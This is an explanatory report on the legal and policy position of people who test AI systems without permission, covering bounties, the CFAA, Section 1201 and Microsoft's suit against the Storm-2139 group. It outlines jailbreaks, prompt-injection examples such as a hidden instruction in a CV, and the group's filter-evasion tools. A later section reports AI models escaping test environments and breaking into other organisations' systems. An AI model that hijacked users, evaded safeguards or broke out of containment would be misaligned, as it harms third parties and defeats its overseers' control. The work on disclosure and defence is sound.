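# Testing AI systems without permission: researchers, attackers and how vendors respond

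## What counts as permission to test an AI system

People outside an AI company often test its products for weaknesses with the same methods as attackers. Two people with ordinary accounts on the same chatbot might send it the same prompts, worded to draw out instructions that the model normally refuses to give, and both might succeed. One saves the answer as evidence and reports it to the company without going further, while the other uses the instructions. Until the answer arrives, the company cannot tell the two apart from its records, and both may have broken the same clause of the terms they accepted. They differ in what they do afterwards, and in whether the first had permission from someone entitled to give it.

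### Terms

The vendor is the company that makes or runs the AI system under test. Authorisation means permission to test, which can come from a contract, a published policy or the law. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. The US Department of Justice set out this definition for computer security in 2022. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extended it to cover attempts to elicit any behaviour that a vendor's usage policy disallows.

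A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden outputs, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may yield only one answer. Prompt injection is an attack on the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model then acts against the user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it.

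Red teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In computer security, the term used to mean testing by a group that the target had authorised. Longpre and colleagues point out that AI researchers use it more loosely, for testing by outsiders with or without the vendor's consent.

Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for flaws they report under its rules. Others run disclosure programmes, which take reports but pay nothing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bounty, about 16% ran a disclosure programme and 36% had no public channel for reports. A programme's scope defines which systems researchers may test, which methods they may use and which kinds of flaw they may look for.

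Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, while under full disclosure the researcher publishes at once. Vendors prefer coordinated disclosure and usually write it into their rules. For example, OpenAI asks researchers who use its security bounty to keep the details confidential until its staff release them, which it aims to do within 90 days.

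A vendor can also promise not to punish researchers who keep to stated rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or report them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because a vendor that does not intend to sue can still end a project by closing an account.

Safe harbour and scope are separate, though easily confused. OpenAI puts jailbreaks strictly out of scope in its security bounty and pays nothing for them, yet it extends safe harbour to people who study them in line with its policy. In the same document, it tells researchers to leave out-of-scope systems alone. "Out of scope" can therefore mean either that the vendor will not pay for a finding or that the researcher must not touch the system, and testers have to work out which.

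### Three sources of permission

Permission to test depends first on the vendor's terms, which users must accept before they can use most commercial models. When Longpre and colleagues compared the terms of the leading vendors in early 2024, they found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what red teamers do, including jailbreaking. A vendor can enforce such terms by closing the account or by going to court. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit reverse engineering, scraping and any use of its services to gain unauthorised access to a system. These documents change often. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks them, lists a revision of Anthropic's usage policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026 and adds a verification programme for security work that could serve attack or defence.

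A published testing policy can override a vendor's other terms. OpenAI tells researchers that they "are authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy", and that the policy prevails where it conflicts with another agreement. Some permission goes only to people the vendor has picked. For its bounty on biological risks, OpenAI takes applications, names the model that people may test and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. In its usage rules on computer attacks, Anthropic bans users from bypassing security controls without authorisation but exempts work that a system's owner has approved or that falls within a bounty or disclosure policy.

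The third source of permission is the law, which vendors don't control. In the United States, the main statutes are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the copyright code, which forbids breaking technical locks on protected works. A vendor's safe harbour can remove the threat of a civil suit from that vendor, but it cannot bind a prosecutor. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

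A test can satisfy one of these sources and breach another. Suppose a researcher tests whether an image generator will produce pictures that are illegal to make. The account's terms forbid the attempt, but the vendor's testing policy waives those terms for researchers who follow its rules, as this one does. If the safeguards fail, the researcher has still made an illegal picture, and in some jurisdictions that is a strict liability offence, meaning that intent is no defence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only one gave reporters any guidance on child sexual abuse material, the category where a well-meant report can itself distribute something illegal.

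Permission from one company does not extend to another. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty that rewards people who show how hidden text can hijack one of its agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing or sending messages. Where the agent connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links, testers must also follow the terms of whoever runs those tools. Someone who plants hidden instructions in another firm's service may have OpenAI's permission and still breach their contract with that firm.

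### From legal threats to bounties

Vendors did not always welcome outside security research. A researcher who reported a flaw in conventional software might face legal threats from the company, and Longpre and colleagues cite accounts, published between 2001 and 2021, of threats and lawsuits against academics. Section 1201 hindered security work enough that researchers asked for an exemption. But companies also learned that outsiders' reports were useful. According to research that Piao and colleagues review, bounties bring in more reports and often cost less than in-house security work. Bounty programs are now run by 72% of the Fortune 100. In 2022, the year of the Justice Department's policy, HackerOne issued a standard safe harbour that companies could adopt unchanged. HackerOne wrote it for security research and did not mention AI.

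AI vendors adopted the practice late and piecemeal. The earliest reference to AI that Piao and colleagues found in a disclosure policy dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a platform that manages such programmes. A day later, Fortune (2023) reported that 14 flaws had been found and that the average payout was $1,287.50. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) added a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, but only for systems they own or control. Only 18% of the AI vendors in the Piao study mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

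### Where AI does not fit the old practice

Part of the trouble is that so many people can test AI systems. Finding a flaw in a web server takes some training, whereas anyone with a chatbot account can try a jailbreak by typing. Many who succeed post the result on social media, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find. Succeeding can be much harder than trying, though. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-defended model, but they found one, as they had in every system they tested.

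What the tester has found also matters. A software bug is usually a coding mistake that a programmer can correct, but whether the behaviour a jailbreak produces counts as a flaw depends on what the vendor meant to prevent. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. OpenAI treats jailbreaks separately from software bugs. In its bounty rules, it describes model safety problems as a poor match for a bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It also excludes jailbreaks from the policy under which it assigns catalogue numbers to software vulnerabilities.

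Other vendors also tend to accept reports of prompt injection but not of jailbreaks. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, three of the 11 vendors that took a position on jailbreaks accepted reports of them, compared with ten of 14 for prompt injection. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. That would explain the difference, since prompt injection harms someone other than the person who carries it out. But the reasoning is weak when the forbidden answer is itself dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, because it can be used outside the session.

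Some security specialists doubt that AI needs its own rules. In their view, which Piao and colleagues describe, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and existing policies already cover it. This seems right for leaks and unauthorised access, but it doesn't help someone testing a jailbreak that exposes no data and gives no access to an account.

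Repair is also less certain. SQL injection, a long-established attack on websites, slips commands to a database through text that the site should treat as data. Programmers can prevent it completely by keeping commands and data apart. David C explains that a language model makes no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and documents, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If someone reports a mistake in his defences against SQL injection, the developer Simon Willison (2025) can correct it and be fully protected again. He does not consider a measure that works 99% of the time a comparable fix. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the flaw will eventually be closed and that publication will then be safe. If the fix is only partial, the researcher and vendor have to agree on how much protection is enough, and they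 may fail to reach agreement.

Finally, one technique may work on several vendors' models. Longpre and colleagues call such weaknesses "universal flaws", using "universal" in a different sense from "universal jailbreak". Companies that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each affected vendor separately, on forms with between seven and 53 fields. *Whisper Leak* (2025), for example, describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from by-products of a system's operation. Its researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and held back publication until November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defences in place. Other providers declined to, and several never replied despite repeated attempts. Publishing exposed the customers of providers that had done nothing, but waiting for every provider to act would have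 meant waiting indefinitely.

### Five questions for each case

Prompts alone do not show whether the sender is a researcher or an attacker, so any judgement has to rest on the surrounding circumstances. Five questions help establish them.

1. **What permission did the tester have?** It may have come from the account's terms, a testing policy or the law, and it may have covered some of the systems involved and not others.
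2. **What did the tester touch?** Reading a model's answers in one's own account is a long way from opening a stranger's data or a vendor's internal systems.
3. **How much did the tester take as proof?** Anthropic's disclosure policy, which CyberScoop quotes, limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. OpenAI tells anyone who comes across other people's data to stop, report it and delete every copy.
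4. **Whom did the tester tell, and when?** The vendor may have heard months before the public, on the same day, or only after someone else noticed.
5. **How did the vendor answer?** It may have fixed the flaw, paid for the report, disputed it, ignored it, closed the account or gone to court.

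## How the law treats testing without permission

In the United States, the first law a tester has to worry about is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1984 as a narrow law against computer trespass, and later amendments and court rulings widened it. It has no exemption for research (*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, 2025). Courts have read it to cover any computer connected to the internet, which includes the servers behind commercial chatbots.

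### What the CFAA forbids

The main offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtaining information from it. The first phrase covers outsiders, who have no right to use the computer, and the second covers insiders who go beyond the parts they may use. Separate provisions make it a crime to damage a computer intentionally by knowingly sending it a program, code or command, or to access one without authorisation and recklessly cause damage.

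Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue, usually only if the loss is at least $5,000. A vendor can therefore sue a tester under the CFAA even if prosecutors don't bring charges.

For years courts disagreed about when people who already had some access to a system exceeded their authorised access. Some held that breaking a website's terms of service was enough, while others required getting round a technical barrier. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in ways its terms forbade could violate the act, depending on which court heard the case.

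The Supreme Court largely settled what it means to exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, used his valid login to look up information in a police database for money, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either may enter an area of a computer or may not. A person violates the act by obtaining information from areas that are closed to them, such as files, folders or databases, but not by entering an open area for a bad reason.

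*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that misusing a site to which one has lawful access no longer violates the CFAA. That is probably right for most chatbot users, but the Court did not say that only technical barriers can make access unauthorized. A vendor could still argue that a sufficiently clear contract term can do so too.

### The promise not to prosecute

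In May 2022, the Department of Justice promised not to charge people for good-faith security research. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research. The department also listed other conduct that would not justify charges by itself, including using a pseudonym on a site that bans them and violating an access restriction in a site's terms of service. Prosecutors were to concentrate on people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered a part of a computer that was closed to them, such as other users' email. They must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the specialists' advice.

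The policy has no effect on civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, so a vendor can sue over research that federal prosecutors would not charge. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own statutes. California's anti-hacking law, for example, closely resembles the CFAA. The department can also withdraw the policy, because Congress did not write it into the act.

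The department defined good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". That definition clearly covers testing whether a chatbot leaks customers' data, but it may not cover testing whether the chatbot gives worse housing advice to Black users, even if the method is the same. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, list discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate imagery among the subjects that existing protections may not cover. They reported in 2024 that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne had also pressed the department for guidance on AI and issued its own safe harbour when none came.

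In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot is therefore an unlikely target, but a tester who sends an AI agent to probe other companies' systems faces a greater risk of prosecution.

### One prompt, sent four ways

Suppose a vendor has tried to stop its commercial assistant from revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the vendor adds to each user's message. A tester who means no harm finds a prompt that gets the model to reveal them anyway. Whether this violates the CFAA depends largely on how the prompt reaches the model.

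Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar analysed most of the possibilities in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 working paper. They call a jailbreak "direct" prompt injection, and what is usually called prompt injection "indirect".

In the first variant, the tester uses their own paid account. They are allowed to use the assistant, so liability depends on whether the system prompt is in a separate area that is closed to them. The Supreme Court's examples of files and folders are little help here, because nobody has established what the "areas" of a language model are. Albert and colleagues find two answers in the judgment. In some passages the Court described the offence as entering a closed area. The tester doesn't enter one, because they type only where they are allowed to and the model replies. The paper compares this to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the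 person inside into giving away a secret. In other passages the Court spoke only of obtaining information located in an off-limits area, and on that reading it may be enough that the tester got what the safeguards were meant to withhold. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case for liability, but not a definitive one.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a safeguard is a restriction written in code and that getting past it is access without authorisation, whether the model stored the resulting text or generated it. He compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal under the CFAA. He accepts that Kerr's distinction between real barriers and mere speed bumps is a weak point for his position, because it is hard to say how well a safeguard has to work before it counts as a barrier.

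The comparison with SQL injection fits some jailbreaks better than others. An SQL injection attack extracts existing records that the attacker isn't allowed to read. A jailbreak that extracts a system prompt or another customer's data is similar, because the vendor stores that information and withholds it from the user. But when a model composes instructions for hotwiring a car, the vendor had no such document to withhold. If a court ever accepts Kilovaty's argument, it will more likely be in a case about a system prompt or another customer's data.

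The provisions on damage are less of a threat to this tester. Courts have generally held that merely disclosing information, even confidential information, is not damage, because the computer still works as before. That would change if the prompt slowed the service or altered what other customers received. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, a federal appeals court accepted that a union's flood of calls and emails had caused damage by making a company's systems harder to use. Albert and colleagues think that a prompt which disrupts a model's service for others, even temporarily, would also count as damage. A lasting change could be harder to prove, since a vendor would have to show that the prompt caused it and not something else.

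A tester facing such a claim could also invoke free speech, since the supposed hacking tool is a sentence in English. In the nearest precedent, from 2008, the Boston transit authority went to court over a conference talk in which students planned to explain how to ride the subway for free. The authority argued that giving the talk would count as transmitting harmful "information" under the CFAA. At a hearing, the judge indicated that he read "information" more narrowly, to mean something like a program or a command. The case then settled, so he never explained his reasoning in an opinion. A court could still reject the free-speech defence by reasoning that a prompt works on a model much as code works on a computer.

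In the second variant, the tester sends the same prompt with a stolen API key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer's software to the vendor. This case is legally straightforward because the tester has no permission to use the service, and obtaining any information completes the offence. Albert and colleagues stress that good motives do not help, because the CFAA requires only that the person meant to gain access. The 2022 charging policy offers little protection either, since a tester who runs up charges on a stranger's account will struggle to show that they designed the work to avoid harm. Microsoft has relied on the CFAA against people who used its customers' stolen keys.

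In the third variant, the tester hides the instructions in an email to a stranger. The stranger asks their own assistant to summarise the message, and the assistant sends its system prompt to the tester. It is unclear who accessed what, because the stranger was entitled to use the assistant and did not know about the instructions, while the tester never logged in to it. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. A prosecutor could reply that the stranger was only a conduit for the tester's own intrusion. Albert and colleagues discuss that theory for attacks on training data, but call it novel and say a court might not accept it.

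This result is odd because the third variant is the only one of the four that uses a bystander's own assistant against them. The gap would be smaller if the instructions caused damage, but the act requires the sender to have intended it, and the bystander is arguably the one who passed the instructions on. A careful researcher can avoid most of these problems by using a second account of their own to play the bystander.

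The fourth tester has already lost one account for jailbreaking and opens another. Under the 2022 policy, using a false name or breaking the terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. A vendor bringing a civil suit would argue that the ban ended all permission to use its service. It could cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The tester is in a better position if an automated filter closed the account than if the vendor sent such a letter.

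*AI Gone Rogue*, a review of the law by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) for the firm Ballard Spahr, found that as of August 2026 no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models. The review deals with a different kind of unauthorised testing, in which vendors were testing their own models and the models broke into other organisations' systems without permission. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced when the models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during evaluations.

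Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to switch off safeguards and leave a capable model with a route to the internet. But the provision they rely on applies recklessness only to the damage and still requires the access itself to be intentional, a difficulty they do not resolve. Their best precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and done damage without further direction from him. However, Morris released a program designed to spread to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its models.

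### The request for an exemption from Section 1201

Testers who feared copyright law could ask the government for an exemption from Section 1201. The section prohibits bypassing a technical lock only if the lock "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, which can be a piece of software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the prohibition is stopping them, or probably will stop them, from doing something that does not infringe copyright.

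In the rulemaking round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne, the advocacy group OpenPolicy and a group of academics, some of whom wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, supported the request but wanted the exemption to cover research into AI "trustworthiness" in general, including discrimination and harmful outputs, on any device that runs an AI system. An exemption for security research already existed, but they feared it would not protect someone who got a model to discriminate by race in order to show that it could. They also said that account bans and the threat of liability were discouraging researchers. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of legal protection for AI research.

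Three groups opposed the exemption. ACT, a trade association for app developers, thought it had no clear limits and could damage all software markets. The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would cover any disc player with AI in it. A coalition of copyright owners argued that the supporters had not identified any technical lock they needed to break. The opponents said the real obstacle was the vendors' terms of use, and the coalition's lawyer told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". They also thought it was too early to make new law for a young technology through a copyright proceeding.

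In reply, the supporters named three kinds of barrier: account requirements, limits on how fast a user may send requests, and safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful output. The Register's decision depended on whether any of these counted as a lock under Section 1201.

The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the Register's reasoning. She narrowed the request to generative AI that vendors run as an online service, because nobody had reported trouble in any other setting. She called the research valuable and found it likely to be fair use. But she concluded that the obstacle was vendors' power to shut people out of systems they controlled, not Section 1201, and that an exemption would not change that power.

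She then went through the barriers one by one. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a person needs to apply some information, process or treatment to get to the work. A login fits that definition because a user has to supply a password or key, so hacking the login system could violate Section 1201. But the supporters had described researchers who opened new accounts after a ban or borrowed a colleague's. Most district courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person has no permission to use them. In the Register's view, the fourth tester's new account is therefore outside the statute. On the courts' reasoning, the second tester's stolen key may be outside it too, although using the key is the clearest violation of the CFAA.

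Rate limits did not qualify as locks, because they only require users to hold back and not to supply anything. One of the supporters' ways round the limits was to add a growing delay after each error message, and the Register pointed out that OpenAI's own documentation teaches customers to do this. The other was to switch between internet addresses, which she thought was probably not circumvention either, though she called the record thin.

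The Register distinguished three kinds of safeguard: filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model, hidden instructions that steer it, and training that makes it less likely to produce harmful text. None of them requires the user to supply a key. They let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts in ordinary use, and the filters sometimes fail without any attack. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt. In her view, the technique closest to circumvention was appending a string of seemingly random text that makes the model comply, but even this might not bypass the training any more than a cleverly worded request does. She also doubted that Section 1201 covers fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples), because studies had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

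The evidence of harm did not persuade the Register either. One study had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but it did not attribute this to Section 1201. It also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no such trouble. An artist whom Midjourney had banned opened more accounts, and nothing suggested that the company had threatened him with a claim under the statute. No one gave an example of a researcher dropping a project for fear of Section 1201. The Register was also concerned that an exemption could backfire by implying that similar work without an exemption was illegal, when it probably was not.

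The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these proceedings, disagreed in part. It accepted that new accounts and rate limits fell outside the statute, but thought that extracting a system prompt was different because the vendor had trained the model not to reveal it. In its view, all four testers would be circumventing a technical measure. The Register replied that jailbreak prompts were unlikely to do so on the evidence before her. The NTIA also asked her to read the existing exemption for security research as covering some work on bias. She refused, partly because that exemption applies only to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or to systems whose owner has agreed to the testing. Even the broader reading would therefore have done little for people who test a vendor's servers without permission.

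Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Geiger and Chopra welcomed the reasoning, even though their side had lost. A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 suit over a jailbreak can now cite the Register's analysis, but she limited it to the record before her, and a court is free to disagree with it. An exemption would have made the conduct lawful under Section 1201. Breaking encryption to study a model for purposes other than security probably remains illegal.

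The U.S. Copyright Office's next round of rulemaking on exemptions is under way. A rejected exemption does not carry over, so anyone who wanted one for AI research had to file a new petition by 24 August 2026. The Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October 2026, and the exemptions it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030. After the 2024 decision, a convincing petition would need to identify a technical lock that researchers have to break and at least one project that the statute has prevented.

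### What the contract adds

When neither statute applies, the vendor can still rely on its terms of service. New terms took effect on 15 January 2026 at X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok. According to PiunikaWeb, they explicitly forbid jailbreaking, prompt injection and "prompt engineering" intended to override safety controls, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts. Prompt engineering normally just means wording a request carefully to get a better answer. Under such a clause, whether it is allowed depends on what the user was trying to achieve, which the vendor has to infer from the prompts.

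The four testers fare differently under contract law than under the CFAA. The tester with a paid account has the best defence under the CFAA but is plainly in breach of contract if the terms forbid jailbreaking. The tester who comes back after a ban is also in breach if the terms forbid returning. The user of a stolen key and the person who hides instructions in an email may never have agreed to the vendor's terms. A vendor that sues for breach usually recovers little unless it can prove that it lost money, so most testers have more reason to fear suspension than a lawsuit.

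Terms can also restrict what testers publish. Anthropic's disclosure policy requires researchers to notify the company before they reveal a vulnerability to anyone else, although the company writes that it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Some vendors offer a legal safe harbour, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models asks companies for something similar.

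### Britain and Portugal

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data while knowing that the person entitled to control access has not consented. A researcher with good intentions therefore has no special defence, and the security industry's CyberUp campaign has for years asked Parliament to create one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits.

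That same month, a Portuguese decree that brought EU cybersecurity rules into national law also added an exemption to the country's cybercrime act. It covers people who access a system without permission solely to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay, and must go no further than they need to. They must promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep data confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix. The exemption excludes disruptive methods such as denial-of-service attacks, as well as phishing and other social engineering.

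A tester who hijacks an assistant to expose a data leak could plausibly meet those conditions. Someone who gets a chatbot to write forbidden instructions would first have to convince a Portuguese court that the chatbot's response reveals a vulnerability in an information system.

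## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access to its AI service

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The company alleged that they had used API keys stolen from its customers to generate images that its rules prohibit, and had sold the same access to others. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139, and nearly everything publicly known about it comes from the company's court filings and blog posts.

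### How the scheme worked

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives business customers paid access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Anyone with a customer's API key can use the service at that customer's expense. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company says it discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and traced it to keys stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It did not know how the group had obtained every key, but programmers sometimes publish code that still contains one. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the announcement of the suit by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, Masada wrote that the group had exploited credentials exposed on public websites.

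The service consisted of an app and a relay server. Users typed a description into the app and got an image back, without having to write code. The relay server passed their requests to Microsoft. Together, the app and server attached a stolen key to each request and made the request look like a real customer's.

Microsoft checked every prompt and result with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It also automatically rewrote image prompts to make them safer. The app tried to prevent this rewriting and notified users when the filter had rejected a prompt. Microsoft alleges that these features helped the group work out how to get past the filter. The relay could also remove the hidden data that identified an image as made by the service. By Microsoft's count, the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities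 made without their consent.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them to users, often at several levels of price and service, and users made the images. The roles overlap. Microsoft later named four people and describes them all as primary developers of the tools, but its chart of the group shows three of them as providers.

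### The suit and the seizure

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* dates the original complaint to 19 December 2024. The complaint identified nobody by name. Microsoft argued that a Virginia court could hear the case because the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia, and stored its images on a computer in the state. The judge issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

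In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to refile them. It was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

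The amended complaint makes seven claims. "Doe 3" is an unnamed person who appears to live in Austria and was linked to one of the group's websites.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entering its computers without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Everyone except Yuen |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Getting past the key system and the content filters | Everyone except Yuen |
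| Section 1201, trafficking | Making and supplying tools for getting past its technical locks | The four named defendants and Doe 3 |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Making or distributing images whose hidden data names Microsoft as the source | Yadegarnia, Tấn, Krysiak, Doe 3 and the four users who made harmful images |
| RICO (racketeering) | Running an enterprise that committed fraud with stolen keys | The four named defendants, Doe 3 and the same four users |
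| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | Burdening its computers through unauthorised access | Everyone except Yuen |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | Draining the accounts of customers who had contracts with it | Everyone except Yuen |

Under Section 1201, Microsoft can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its actual losses. It alleges at least 2,500 acts, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft would have difficulty collecting that from people in Iran or Vietnam, and money does not seem to have been its main purpose.

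Microsoft says it sued to stop the defendants, dismantle their operation, deter others and set a precedent against the misuse of AI. Masada said the seized website would also help the company identify the people involved and learn how they made money. A lawsuit was a sensible way to do that, since Microsoft had cancelled and replaced the stolen keys by September 2024 but still didn't know who had used them. Ten weeks after suing, it had the names of four people involved.

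The evidence of deterrence is weaker. After the seizure, members of the group speculated in their channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. They were clearly alarmed, but that doesn't show that they stopped or that anyone else was deterred from stealing keys. Microsoft told the court that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys.

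The case has no publicly reported outcome beyond these early orders. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its Digital Crimes Unit's operations with entries up to June 2026, Microsoft reports arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another. It claims to have cut off Storm-2139's revenue, but mentions no judgment or arrest there. A preliminary injunction requires a plaintiff to show that it is likely to win, so the early orders did not settle whether each of the seven claims is sound.

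### What made it an attack

According to Microsoft, the defendants had no permission from Microsoft or from the companies whose keys they used. They entered those companies' accounts and ran down their balances, although Microsoft does not allege that they read the companies' data. They generated thousands of images, far more than a researcher would have needed to prove that the filter could fail. They told Microsoft nothing and gave their customers detailed instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft responded by cancelling the keys, strengthening its safeguards and going to court.

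Four features mark this as an attack:

- The defendants got in with stolen credentials, at the expense of the customers they had stolen from.
- They resold the access.
- The images harmed third parties, namely the people they depicted.
- Nobody reported the weakness to the vendor.

Microsoft also sued three users, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, over stolen credentials alone. It had no sign that they had made anything that broke its terms. A researcher who found an exposed key and used it only to test the filters would be in much the same position.

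Resale and harmful output increased the number of claims a defendant faced. The three users with no harmful images did not face the trademark and racketeering claims, and only the people who supplied the tools faced the trafficking claim. None of the seven claims depends on a failure to report the weakness, so reporting it would not have been a defence. Reporting would matter more to a federal prosecutor deciding whether someone had acted in good faith.

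### Whether the claims reach a researcher with their own account

In its announcements, Microsoft emphasises tools "specifically designed to bypass the safety guardrails" of AI services. That phrase would also describe software that researchers write to test those guardrails. The legal claims are narrower, and most of them would fail against someone who jailbreaks the service from their own account.

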